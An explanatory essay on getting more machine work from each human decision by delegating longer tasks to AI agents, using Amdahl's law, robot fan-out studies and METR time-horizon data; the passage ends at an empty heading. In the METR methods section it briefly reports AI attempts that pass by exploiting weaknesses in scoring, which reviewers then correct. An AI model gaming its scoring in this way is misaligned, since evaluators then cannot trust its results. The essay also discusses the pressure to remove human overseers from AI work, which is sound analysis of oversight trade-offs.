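# Longer delegated tasks as a way to get more machine work from each human decision

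## The limit that human direction sets on machine work

An AI system that acts only on instructions needs people to set its tasks, answer questions that come up along the way, and check the results before anyone relies on them. Human work does not get cheaper or faster the way computing does. So wherever people keep directing the work, there is a point past which faster machines, or more of them, add almost nothing, because the work cannot continue until a person acts. One proposed way to loosen this limit is to delegate longer tasks, so that each instruction sets off more work.

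A *human decision* is one act of direction by a person: setting a task, answering a question, approving a step, or accepting or rejecting a result. *Machine work* is the useful work an AI system does, usually measured in the hours a skilled person would have needed to do it. If a system takes ten minutes to draft a contract that would have taken a lawyer six hours, it has done six hours of machine work, provided the contract is good enough to use.

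### Services that people direct

One well-known plan for safe advanced AI depends on people staying in this directing role. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large and growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Each service does one kind of task and stops, delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his standard example, a system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but its job would still begin with one text and end with another. Because one service would build new services, the collection could in time cover any task people wanted done. Drexler was arguing against a picture then common among safety researchers, in which advanced AI arrives as a single agent with general abilities, its own goals and the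 power to improve itself.

In Drexler's sketch of engineering design, people supply the direction. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's loose description into technical specifications. At the core, a loop generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives. Drexler regards finding out what people want as part of designing something for them, not as a drag on the process. But he accepts that people inside a fast loop can slow it down, so for basic research on AI algorithms he would put them outside the loop, where they set objectives, assess results and watch for trouble. He expects many applications that act on the world, by contrast, to need repeated rounds of development with a lot of human involvement.

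The obvious objection is that such services have to wait for people, while a self-directed agent does not. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) illustrates this with a chief executive. Once the executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expected the narrow systems to then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Ngo also doubted that complex work splits neatly into separate parts. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. If he is right, dividing such work into short tasks and combining the results will take extra human time.

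Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* illustrates this limit with a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However good the program becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while a rival that drops the overseer doesn't face that limit. But with few people in the loop, a trading firm may struggle to find a fault and step in before the losses mount. Gwern interprets the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital this way.

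### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic here comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the single fast processor against machines with many processors working side by side. Part of a computation has to run in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for that part. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version of the rule. Let f be the share of the original work time that gets faster, and k the factor by which it gets faster. The speed-up of the whole job, S, is then

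S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

To see why, call the original time 1. The part that isn't sped up still takes 1 − f, and the rest shrinks from f to f/k. S is the old total divided by the new one. As k grows, f/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. Hill and Marty give the example of a computation that is 99% parallelizable. With 16 processors it runs about 14 times faster, but with 1,024 it runs only 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster.

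The time people spend directing and checking work limits how much machines can speed up a project. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of work, and people must still do 10 of those hours as direction and checking. If machines do the other 90 hours of work a hundred times faster, that part takes 54 minutes and the whole project takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Making the machines another ten times faster would reduce the total only to roughly 10.1 hours. However fast the machines are, the speed-up can't exceed 10 times, because people still need their 10 hours. If people had to supply only 2% of the original time, the limit would be 50 times.

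| Speed-up of the machines' part (k) | Whole job, people supply 10% | Whole job, people supply 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 47.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 50 |

If machines are ten times faster than people, the smaller human share increases the total speed-up moderately. If machines are a hundred times faster, it more than triples the total speed-up, while making them another ten times faster would add just 8%.

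The pressure to remove people grows as the machines improve, because the same human work takes up a larger share of the elapsed time. The 10 human hours are a tenth of the original 100-hour project, so removing them would make it 11% faster (Gwern puts the figure for a step of this size at 10%, which is slightly low). In the 10.9-hour version they are more than nine-tenths of the time, and removing them would make the project about twelve times faster.

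Running many jobs at once does not remove the limit set by human direction. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani compares a programmer running several coding agents to a lock that only one process can hold at a time. Starting eight agents lengthens the queue of work awaiting the programmer's judgement but does not speed up that judgement. The limit applies to quantity as well as speed. The *throughput cap* is the most machine work that AI systems can do in a given period when all of it must wait for limited human direction. Faster chips do not raise this cap. Someone who has 40 hours a week for directing, and must supply 10% of the original work time, can direct projects totalling 400 hours, of which 360 are machine work. At 2%, the same 40 hours are enough for 2,000 hours of projects, of which 1,960 are machine work.

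### Running time, computing cost and human hours

People can easily misunderstand each other about how much work an AI system has done, because they can measure it in at least three ways. They can count the system's running time, its computing cost or the hours a person would have needed for the task. For example, a system might fix a fault in a company's billing software in 20 minutes, using four dollars' worth of computing, when a skilled programmer would have needed four hours. (These figures are invented.)

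Computing cost, running time and the amount of machine work done can change independently. If the company runs eight copies of the system at once and keeps the best fix, the computing cost rises eightfold, but the running time stays about the same and the result is still one four-hour repair. If the company's automatic tests are slow, the running time may triple while the cost barely changes, because the system is idle for the extra time. If the system runs all night without making progress and the programmer discards the result in the morning, it has used hours and money but done no machine work.

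Amdahl's law uses the third measure, because f is a share of the time the work originally took. Running time determines the speed-up, k. If four hours of work is done in 20 minutes, k is 12. Computing cost does not appear in the formula.

Human hours are still an awkward unit. Usually nobody did the task by hand, so the figure is an estimate of how long it would have taken, and it depends on whom one imagines doing it. The person who wrote the billing software might have found the fault in an hour, while a new colleague might have needed two days. The measure also fits badly when no one would have paid a person to do the work. But running time and computing cost are worse guides to the value to the user, and they can rise simply because a system is inefficient.

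The distinction between clock time and amount of work matters most for an *unattended run*, a stretch of machine work during which no person looks at it or decides anything. The billing repair ran unattended for 20 minutes by the clock, or four hours by the amount of work. When a company announces that its system ran alone for thirty hours, its customers learn how long they could leave it, but very little about how much work it did.

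### Longer tasks and the human share

Faster machines raise k, while longer delegation is meant to raise f by shrinking the share of the work that people must do. Suppose each task takes 100 minutes of work, including 10 minutes that a person spends directing and checking it. The human share is 10%. If the person instead delegates tasks that take 500 minutes in total and still spends 10 minutes on each, the human share drops to 2% and the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 10 to 50, with no change in the machine. Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed, but here the job grows while the human part stays the same size.

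Longer delegation falls between the two cases that bound RAND's economic model. In one, AI is purely a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents perform tasks on their own at least as well as people do, and can replicate themselves. A person who delegates a day's work at a time still decides what the work is and whether to accept it, but decides much less often.

There are two main objections to longer delegated tasks. First, the longer a system works unseen, the more it can build on a mistake before anybody notices, which makes the mistake harder to correct. Second, a person who delegates a week of work in one instruction also delegates the decisions made during that week, so longer delegation is itself a kind of autonomy. Drexler would answer that people can give up tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones.

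The human share may not shrink at all. The example above assumed that a 500-minute task takes no more directing than a 100-minute one. Liang (2026) instead uses a stylized model in which a task consists of many small decisions, some fraction of them novel, meaning that the agent's prior knowledge does not cover them. The model assumes that the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting grows with the size of the task, so a task five times as long takes five times the effort. Better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but the total still rises in proportion to the task. Liang finds that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or does not grow with it at all, with no intermediate case in which it grows more slowly.

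On those assumptions, the person with 500-minute tasks spends 50 minutes on each, so the share stays at 10% and longer delegation only reduces interruptions. Liang derives this from the model's premises, not from observing people work, and the premise that all human effort scales with the task looks too strong. Explaining how a company's billing system is laid out takes about as long for a small repair as for a large one, while reading the finished code takes longer for a large repair. How much work each human hour yields depends on the balance between effort that is fixed per task and effort that grows with the task.

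## How longer tasks increase the work done per human decision

*Work per decision* is the amount of accepted machine work divided by the number of human decisions it required. Longer tasks raise this ratio almost automatically. If a person makes two decisions per task, one to assign it and one to accept the result, a one-hour task yields half an hour of work per decision and a 40-hour task yields 20 hours.

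But some decisions take much longer than others. Accepting a one-hour repair may take five minutes, while accepting a week's work may take half a day. The throughput cap therefore depends on *work per human hour*, which is accepted machine work divided by the time people spend directing, checking and fixing it. As tasks get longer, this ratio usually rises much more slowly than work per decision, and it may not rise at all.

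### A formula for work per human hour

For tasks of one kind, a simple model gives the work per human hour, G, as

G = p·w / (s + q + r + (1 − p)·f)

Here w is the hours of machine work in the task, and p is the chance that the result is acceptable. The other terms are human time: s for giving instructions, q for answering questions during the run, r for reviewing the result and f for repairing a failure. A fraction 1 − p of the tasks fail, so repairs take (1 − p)·f per task on average. The formula is a simple accounting made for this discussion, not a published result, and the example task figures are invented.

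In the four-hour repair to billing software, suppose the programmer spends 10 minutes describing the fault, 5 answering questions and 15 reviewing the fix. If every fix is acceptable, half an hour of human time yields four hours of work, so G is 8. Now suppose one fix in five fails, and each failure takes another hour of the programmer's time. The failures reduce accepted work to an average of 3.2 hours per task and raise human time to an average of 42 minutes, so G falls to 4.6.

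Repairs can also limit G. If the only way to repair a failure is to do the whole task by hand, f equals w, and G can't exceed p/(1 − p) however little time the person spends on instructions and review. That limit is 4 at 80% success and 1 at 50%. A limit of 1 means the person spends at least an hour for each hour of accepted machine work.

The throughput cap is G times the hours of attention available. A programmer who can spend 30 hours a week directing agents could get 240 hours of work from them at a G of 8, but about 137 at a G of 4.6.

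The terms in the formula depend on each other. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, notes that effort at one point in a task affects how much the person has to monitor, correct and review later. A programmer who writes a two-line instruction reduces s, but may then have to answer more questions and review a worse result.

### When length helps

To isolate the effect of length, assume that every result is acceptable (p = 1) and that each task takes 15 minutes of human time plus 5 minutes for each hour of work in it. A 1-hour task then takes 20 minutes of human time and gives 3 hours of work per human hour. An 8-hour task takes 55 minutes and gives 8.7, and a 40-hour task gives 11.2. The ratio stays below 12 at any length, because each hour of work takes 5 minutes of human time.

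In general, if human time is a + b·w, then work per human hour is G = w/(a + b·w), which approaches 1/b as tasks get longer. G reaches half of this limit at w = a/b and 90% at nine times that length, which are 3 and 27 hours in this example. Most of the gain therefore comes early. Going from one-hour to day-long tasks nearly triples the work per human hour, while going from a day to a week adds only 28%. From 1 to 40 hours, work per decision rises fortyfold, but work per human hour rises less than fourfold.

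The best way to save human time also depends on task length. For one-hour tasks, halving the fixed 15 minutes raises G from 3 to 4.8. For 40-hour tasks, the same saving hardly matters, but halving the 5 minutes per hour of work raises G from 11.2 to 20.9. Someone who already delegates week-long tasks therefore gains more from faster review than from delegating even longer tasks.

G has no ceiling if human time grows more slowly than the work. For example, if human time is 20 minutes multiplied by the square root of the number of hours of work, G doubles each time the task becomes four times as long.

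| Work in the task | Human time, fixed part plus 5 min per hour | G | Human time, square-root growth | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 min | 3.0 | 20 min | 3.0 |
| 8 hours | 55 min | 8.7 | 57 min | 8.5 |
| 40 hours | 3 h 35 min | 11.2 | 2 h 6 min | 19.0 |
| 160 hours | 13 h 35 min | 11.8 | 4 h 13 min | 37.9 |

The two patterns are nearly identical for tasks of one hour and eight hours, and they differ clearly only for tasks of a week or more. Good results with day-long tasks are therefore weak evidence about what month-long tasks would yield. Liang's model rules out the square-root case, but it might still occur if reviewers read a summary and check a sample of the work. A sample can miss a serious error, however. How instruction and review time grow has to be measured.

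AI systems also fail more often on longer tasks, which can cancel the gain. If a failed 8-hour task takes two hours to repair, 8-hour tasks have to succeed at least 62.5% of the time to match 1-hour tasks that never fail.

### One operator and several robots

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to operate several robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, regarded full autonomy as a marginal goal and wanted robots that made the most of human attention. Their *neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can work while the operator ignores it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. *Fan-out* (FO) is the number of robots one person can operate:

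FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot runs for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three other robots while it runs, so the fan-out is four. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling, since each robot needs the operator for a quarter of the time and one divided by a quarter is four.

Neglect time corresponds to how long an AI agent runs unattended, and interaction time to how long a human spends on instructions, questions and review. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) tested a version of longer delegation with robots in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. They had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and used arithmetic problems or a second robot to draw the students' attention away for set periods. After 30 seconds alone, robots that took one instruction per junction had nearly stopped making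 progress, while robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. The waypoint robots also needed much less attention to maintain the same average performance.

The advantage of longer instructions depends on how well the machine can carry them out. It was less clear when eight people drove a real robot around a condemned building. The robot couldn't locate itself precisely, so it sometimes went to the wrong place when given a waypoint. Waypoints still let the operator look away for longer, but the robot performed better with junction-by-junction instructions while the operator was paying attention.

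Letting a robot run longer unattended can also take more human attention than it saves. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could run for a long time on instructions written in formal logic. If writing the logic took the operator long enough, the robot would take more attention overall than one given frequent, simple commands.

Unlike G, fan-out counts machines and uses clock time. Slowing a robot down can therefore raise its fan-out, since it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, varied the speed of robots that people were using to search simulated mazes. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average number in motion dropped from 2.5 to 0.9, so total movement hardly changed, because the operators' attention was already the limit. With robots that could bounce off obstacles and keep going, a fivefold increase in speed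 raised total movement by about 80%.

Fast AI agents can therefore do a lot of work per human hour even with a low fan-out. The billing agent runs for 20 minutes and needs 30 minutes of the programmer's time when nothing fails. Its fan-out is below two, but it does eight hours of work per human hour.

### Testing the fan-out formula

Fan-out rises with the time robots can run alone. Olsen and Wood gave eight people, competing for cash prizes, 18 simulated robots each, more than they expected anyone to use, and counted how many were moving at once. On average, 1.5 robots were moving if they stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 if they could plan a path around nearby obstacles. These numbers rose roughly in step with the time each kind of robot ran between commands. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the number of path-planning robots moving at once rose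 to 9.1.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high because operators redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and set nearby goals when they didn't trust a robot to handle obstacles. The researchers then measured how long robots stayed active between commands in actual use. A test of how long an AI agent can work unaided may similarly overestimate how long it does so in practice, if users step in well before the agent needs them.

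Crandall and colleagues had more success predicting the performance of three-robot teams from measurements of people using one or two robots. Their predictions were close in simple mazes and ranked the different kinds of team almost correctly. In complex mazes, teams of less capable robots did better than predicted. The operators spread these robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest.

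In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings tested four methods from earlier research for predicting the best number of robots, including the fan-out formula, and none consistently predicted the best team size. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people with six or eight robots left more robots in the maze when time ran out. The best team size was between four and six.

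The formula went wrong because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to keep adjusting the robots' routes, which cut their unattended runs short. People with eight mostly let robots run until they reached their goals, which were also farther away. So when Crandall and Cummings applied the formula to larger teams, it gave a higher fan-out. A long unattended run can thus mean that the machine is reliable, or just that its operator is busy elsewhere. As the team grew, people also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

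### Machines that wait

The original formula assumes that the operator helps each robot as soon as it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, with six minutes of neglect time and two of interaction time, a one-minute wait lowers the fan-out from four to three. A machine waits either because the operator is busy with another machine, so that a queue forms, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

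Cummings and Mitchell measured both in a simulation in which twelve people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

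One version, meant to save users' attention, highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes. When the workload was heavy, users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed other problems, and long queues formed later.

For software agents, the two kinds of waiting affect the throughput cap differently. When agents wait in a queue, the person is already busy, so the agents lose time but the person's hours still produce as much work as before. An unnoticed problem can waste the person's time as well as the agents'. In the drone study, the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator wasn't doing anything else, so the operator could have spent those minutes directing the drones. Waiting is also usually more dangerous for a drone in flight than for a coding agent, which can pause safely.

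### Longer tasks and more tasks at once

Longer tasks can raise the throughput cap, while running more agents at once only helps people reach it by filling time they would otherwise spend waiting. Suppose a task contains four hours of work, runs for an hour and needs 20 minutes of human time. With one agent, a person completes 30 tasks in a 40-hour week and is idle for three-quarters of it. Four agents fill the week, and a fifth adds nothing. If the task doubles to eight hours of work, with a two-hour run and 30 minutes of human time, the fan-out rises from four to five and G rises from 12 to 16.

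| Agents running at once | Work per week, 4-hour tasks | Work per week, 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 hours | 128 hours |
| 4 | 480 hours | 512 hours |
| 5 | 480 hours | 640 hours |
| 8 | 480 hours | 640 hours |

These figures assume that all results are acceptable and that agents never have to queue. Longer tasks help more when there are more agents. They add only 7% with one agent, because the person is mostly waiting for the machine, but a third with five or more.

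A person who attends to N agents in turn can keep them all busy only if each runs unattended for at least N − 1 times as long as it needs attention. If each needs ten minutes of attention between runs, eight agents must each run for 70 minutes without help. If they stop after five minutes, even two agents will spend part of their time waiting.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents in their own research organisation at Microsoft. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. They typically started another session because they were waiting for the first. One could hand over 20 sessions in the cloud, but these were small, isolated problems. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort, and sometimes an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One participant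 found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

During short runs, people can't fully turn to something else. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of brief waits for AI agents, reports that people who leave an agent running have to monitor both the agent and their other task, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. One participant described "skipping between conversations" to keep track of several agents.

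Each switch also takes time, because the person has to remember what the agent was doing and work out what has changed. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, because mouse clicks show when an operator selects a drone but not when the operator has understood its situation. In a 2026 survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 58% found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding, although 83% said agents reduced their workload.

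Longer tasks reduce the time a person spends getting back into tasks only if the agent doesn't keep interrupting, because frequent questions divide the person's attention much as a series of short tasks would. If the person needs five minutes to get back into a task before reviewing it, those minutes are part of the fixed human time, and a longer task spreads them over more work. But if the agent in the earlier 8-hour example also stops after each hour of work to ask a question, and the person needs five minutes to get back into the task and one minute to answer, the eight questions add 48 minutes to the original 55, and G falls from 8.7 to 4.7.

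Better tools can recover some of the lost time without longer tasks. Long and colleagues built software that planned which tasks could run side by side, kept a record of each session and flagged agents that needed attention. They gave 16 developers two sets of small coding tasks, allowing 20 minutes for each. With the software, the developers ran 3.3 agents at their busiest moment instead of 2.3, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They were much more likely to report noticing when an agent had finished or needed them, but felt no more able to correct an agent that was going wrong. The experiment didn't require them to review or merge the code, so it left out a large part of the human time that real tasks take.

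## How long a task AI systems can finish, and how reliably

Longer tasks raise the work per human hour only while the results stay good enough to accept. Most of the evidence on how long tasks can get before too many fail comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR reports an AI system's *time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. It measures task length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

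### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an arithmetic mean.

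The AI then attempts each of the same tasks six times independently, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software scores the attempts. Reviewers then look for any that passed by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each system's results:

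P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. P is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is an S-shaped logistic curve, and going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

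horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the expression in the first bracket is a quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. A steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do. METR warns against reading it as the time the system can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

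METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could divide them up. Its multi-hour tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Someone with a thousand small problems can still hand them all over in one instruction, and so get a lot of work per decision from a system with a short time horizon.

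The people METR times are also new to the task. METR describes a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so an agent that completes one may save much less than two hours for someone who already knows the project.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month later, and Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports its horizon as about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted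 in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that far too conservative.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
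| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The first five rows are METR's January figures. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, so its later figures for the same models can differ a little.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, so this most likely means about 40 hours at 50% success. At the same pace, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working month in a little over seven months.

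Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. In one new task, they designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, links the difference to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

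A person who delegates an hour of coding has usually settled what a good result would look like, but a week of work often includes choices that no test can check, such as which of two designs will be easier to maintain. So a 40-hour horizon on tasks with clear criteria doesn't mean a company can delegate any week of its work with an even chance of success.

### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and the length of task a system can do more reliably depends on how its failures build up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's first results well. Each agent has a constant *failure rate*, meaning the same chance of a task-ruining error in every hour of work, measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

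P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is a half-life. If h is 10 hours, an agent succeeds at half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this could happen because a task is a series of steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. METR's early observations fit that explanation, since agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps.

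Under this model, any one horizon is enough to calculate the others. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The fraction falls to 0.15 at 90% and to 0.0145, or about 1/69, at 99%. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 10-hour task could finish tasks of 3 hours 13 minutes with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 9 minutes with 99% reliability.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons on its older task set at about 55 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.36. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters and so can't fit the top and bottom of the data independently. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon,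 because the whole curve becomes flatter.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

Hamilton (2026) objected that METR's logistic curve makes errors on very short tasks vanish, although even the best systems still make some random mistakes. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve instead, which is a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last:

P = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model.

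This led Ord to conclude in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and k had barely changed as models improved. With a k of 0.6, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The 80% horizon drops to 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon to less than a thousandth.

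But a falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the failure rate falls during a task. METR's curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gives 73% at one hour would give only 28% at four, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate is constant on each task. More generally, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a perfectly measured Weibull or logistic curve can't rule out a failure rate that rises during the task.

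In METR's data, success rates vary a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted success rates.

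When a system has an even chance of finishing a task, the uncertainty is mostly about whether the task is of a kind it usually completes or a kind it usually fails, so a second attempt after a failure will often fail too. A user who learns which tasks the system does dependably can delegate those at lengths well beyond its average horizon and keep the others short.

Repeated runs can also separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task. Zhao discusses an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. The smaller gap suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

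This method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, but Zhao's experiments show that it can be harder. They used arithmetic chains in which each step depended on the one before. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such pairs eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when 24 more steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48.

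Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more steps. Longer instructions may therefore make an agent less reliable in themselves. The models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may be different for the best agents, but the result is a reason to be careful about predicting performance on long tasks from performance on short ones.

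### How long a task to delegate

The importance of the curve's shape depends on the reliability a person needs. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the formulas above give the following task lengths.

| Assumption | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 40 h | 12.9 h | 35 min |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 40 h | 6 h | 2 min |
| Logistic curve, as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | 40 h | 14.5 h | 1 h 24 min |

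The last two columns are calculated, not measured. Under all three assumptions, the 80% horizon is between most of a working day and about two days. The 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 40, and the data do little to show which assumption is right. Ord says the logistic curve fits METR's results slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he finds the Weibull more plausible on general grounds and describes 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

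METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and reliable human times are hard to get for very short tasks. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If one task in fifty is broken and an agent fails it, the agent looks less than 99% reliable. But METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, and if the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about six months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about 22 months after.

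The 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how long to make a task. Suppose each task takes 15 minutes of human time plus 5 minutes per hour of work, and repairing a failed task takes a person a quarter of the task's length. If the agent fails at a constant rate and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, one-hour tasks yield 2.9 hours of accepted work per human hour and six-hour tasks yield 6.0. Forty-hour tasks yield only 2.3, because half of them fail and need ten hours of repair each. The best length is about six hours, at which the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

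If the horizon doubles to 80 hours, the best task length rises only to about nine hours, and the work per human hour rises by 18%. The amounts of human time in this example are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. When repair time grows with the length of the task, the best task length grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. If the horizon doubled every few months, the best task length would double only half as often.

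### How well the measurements hold up

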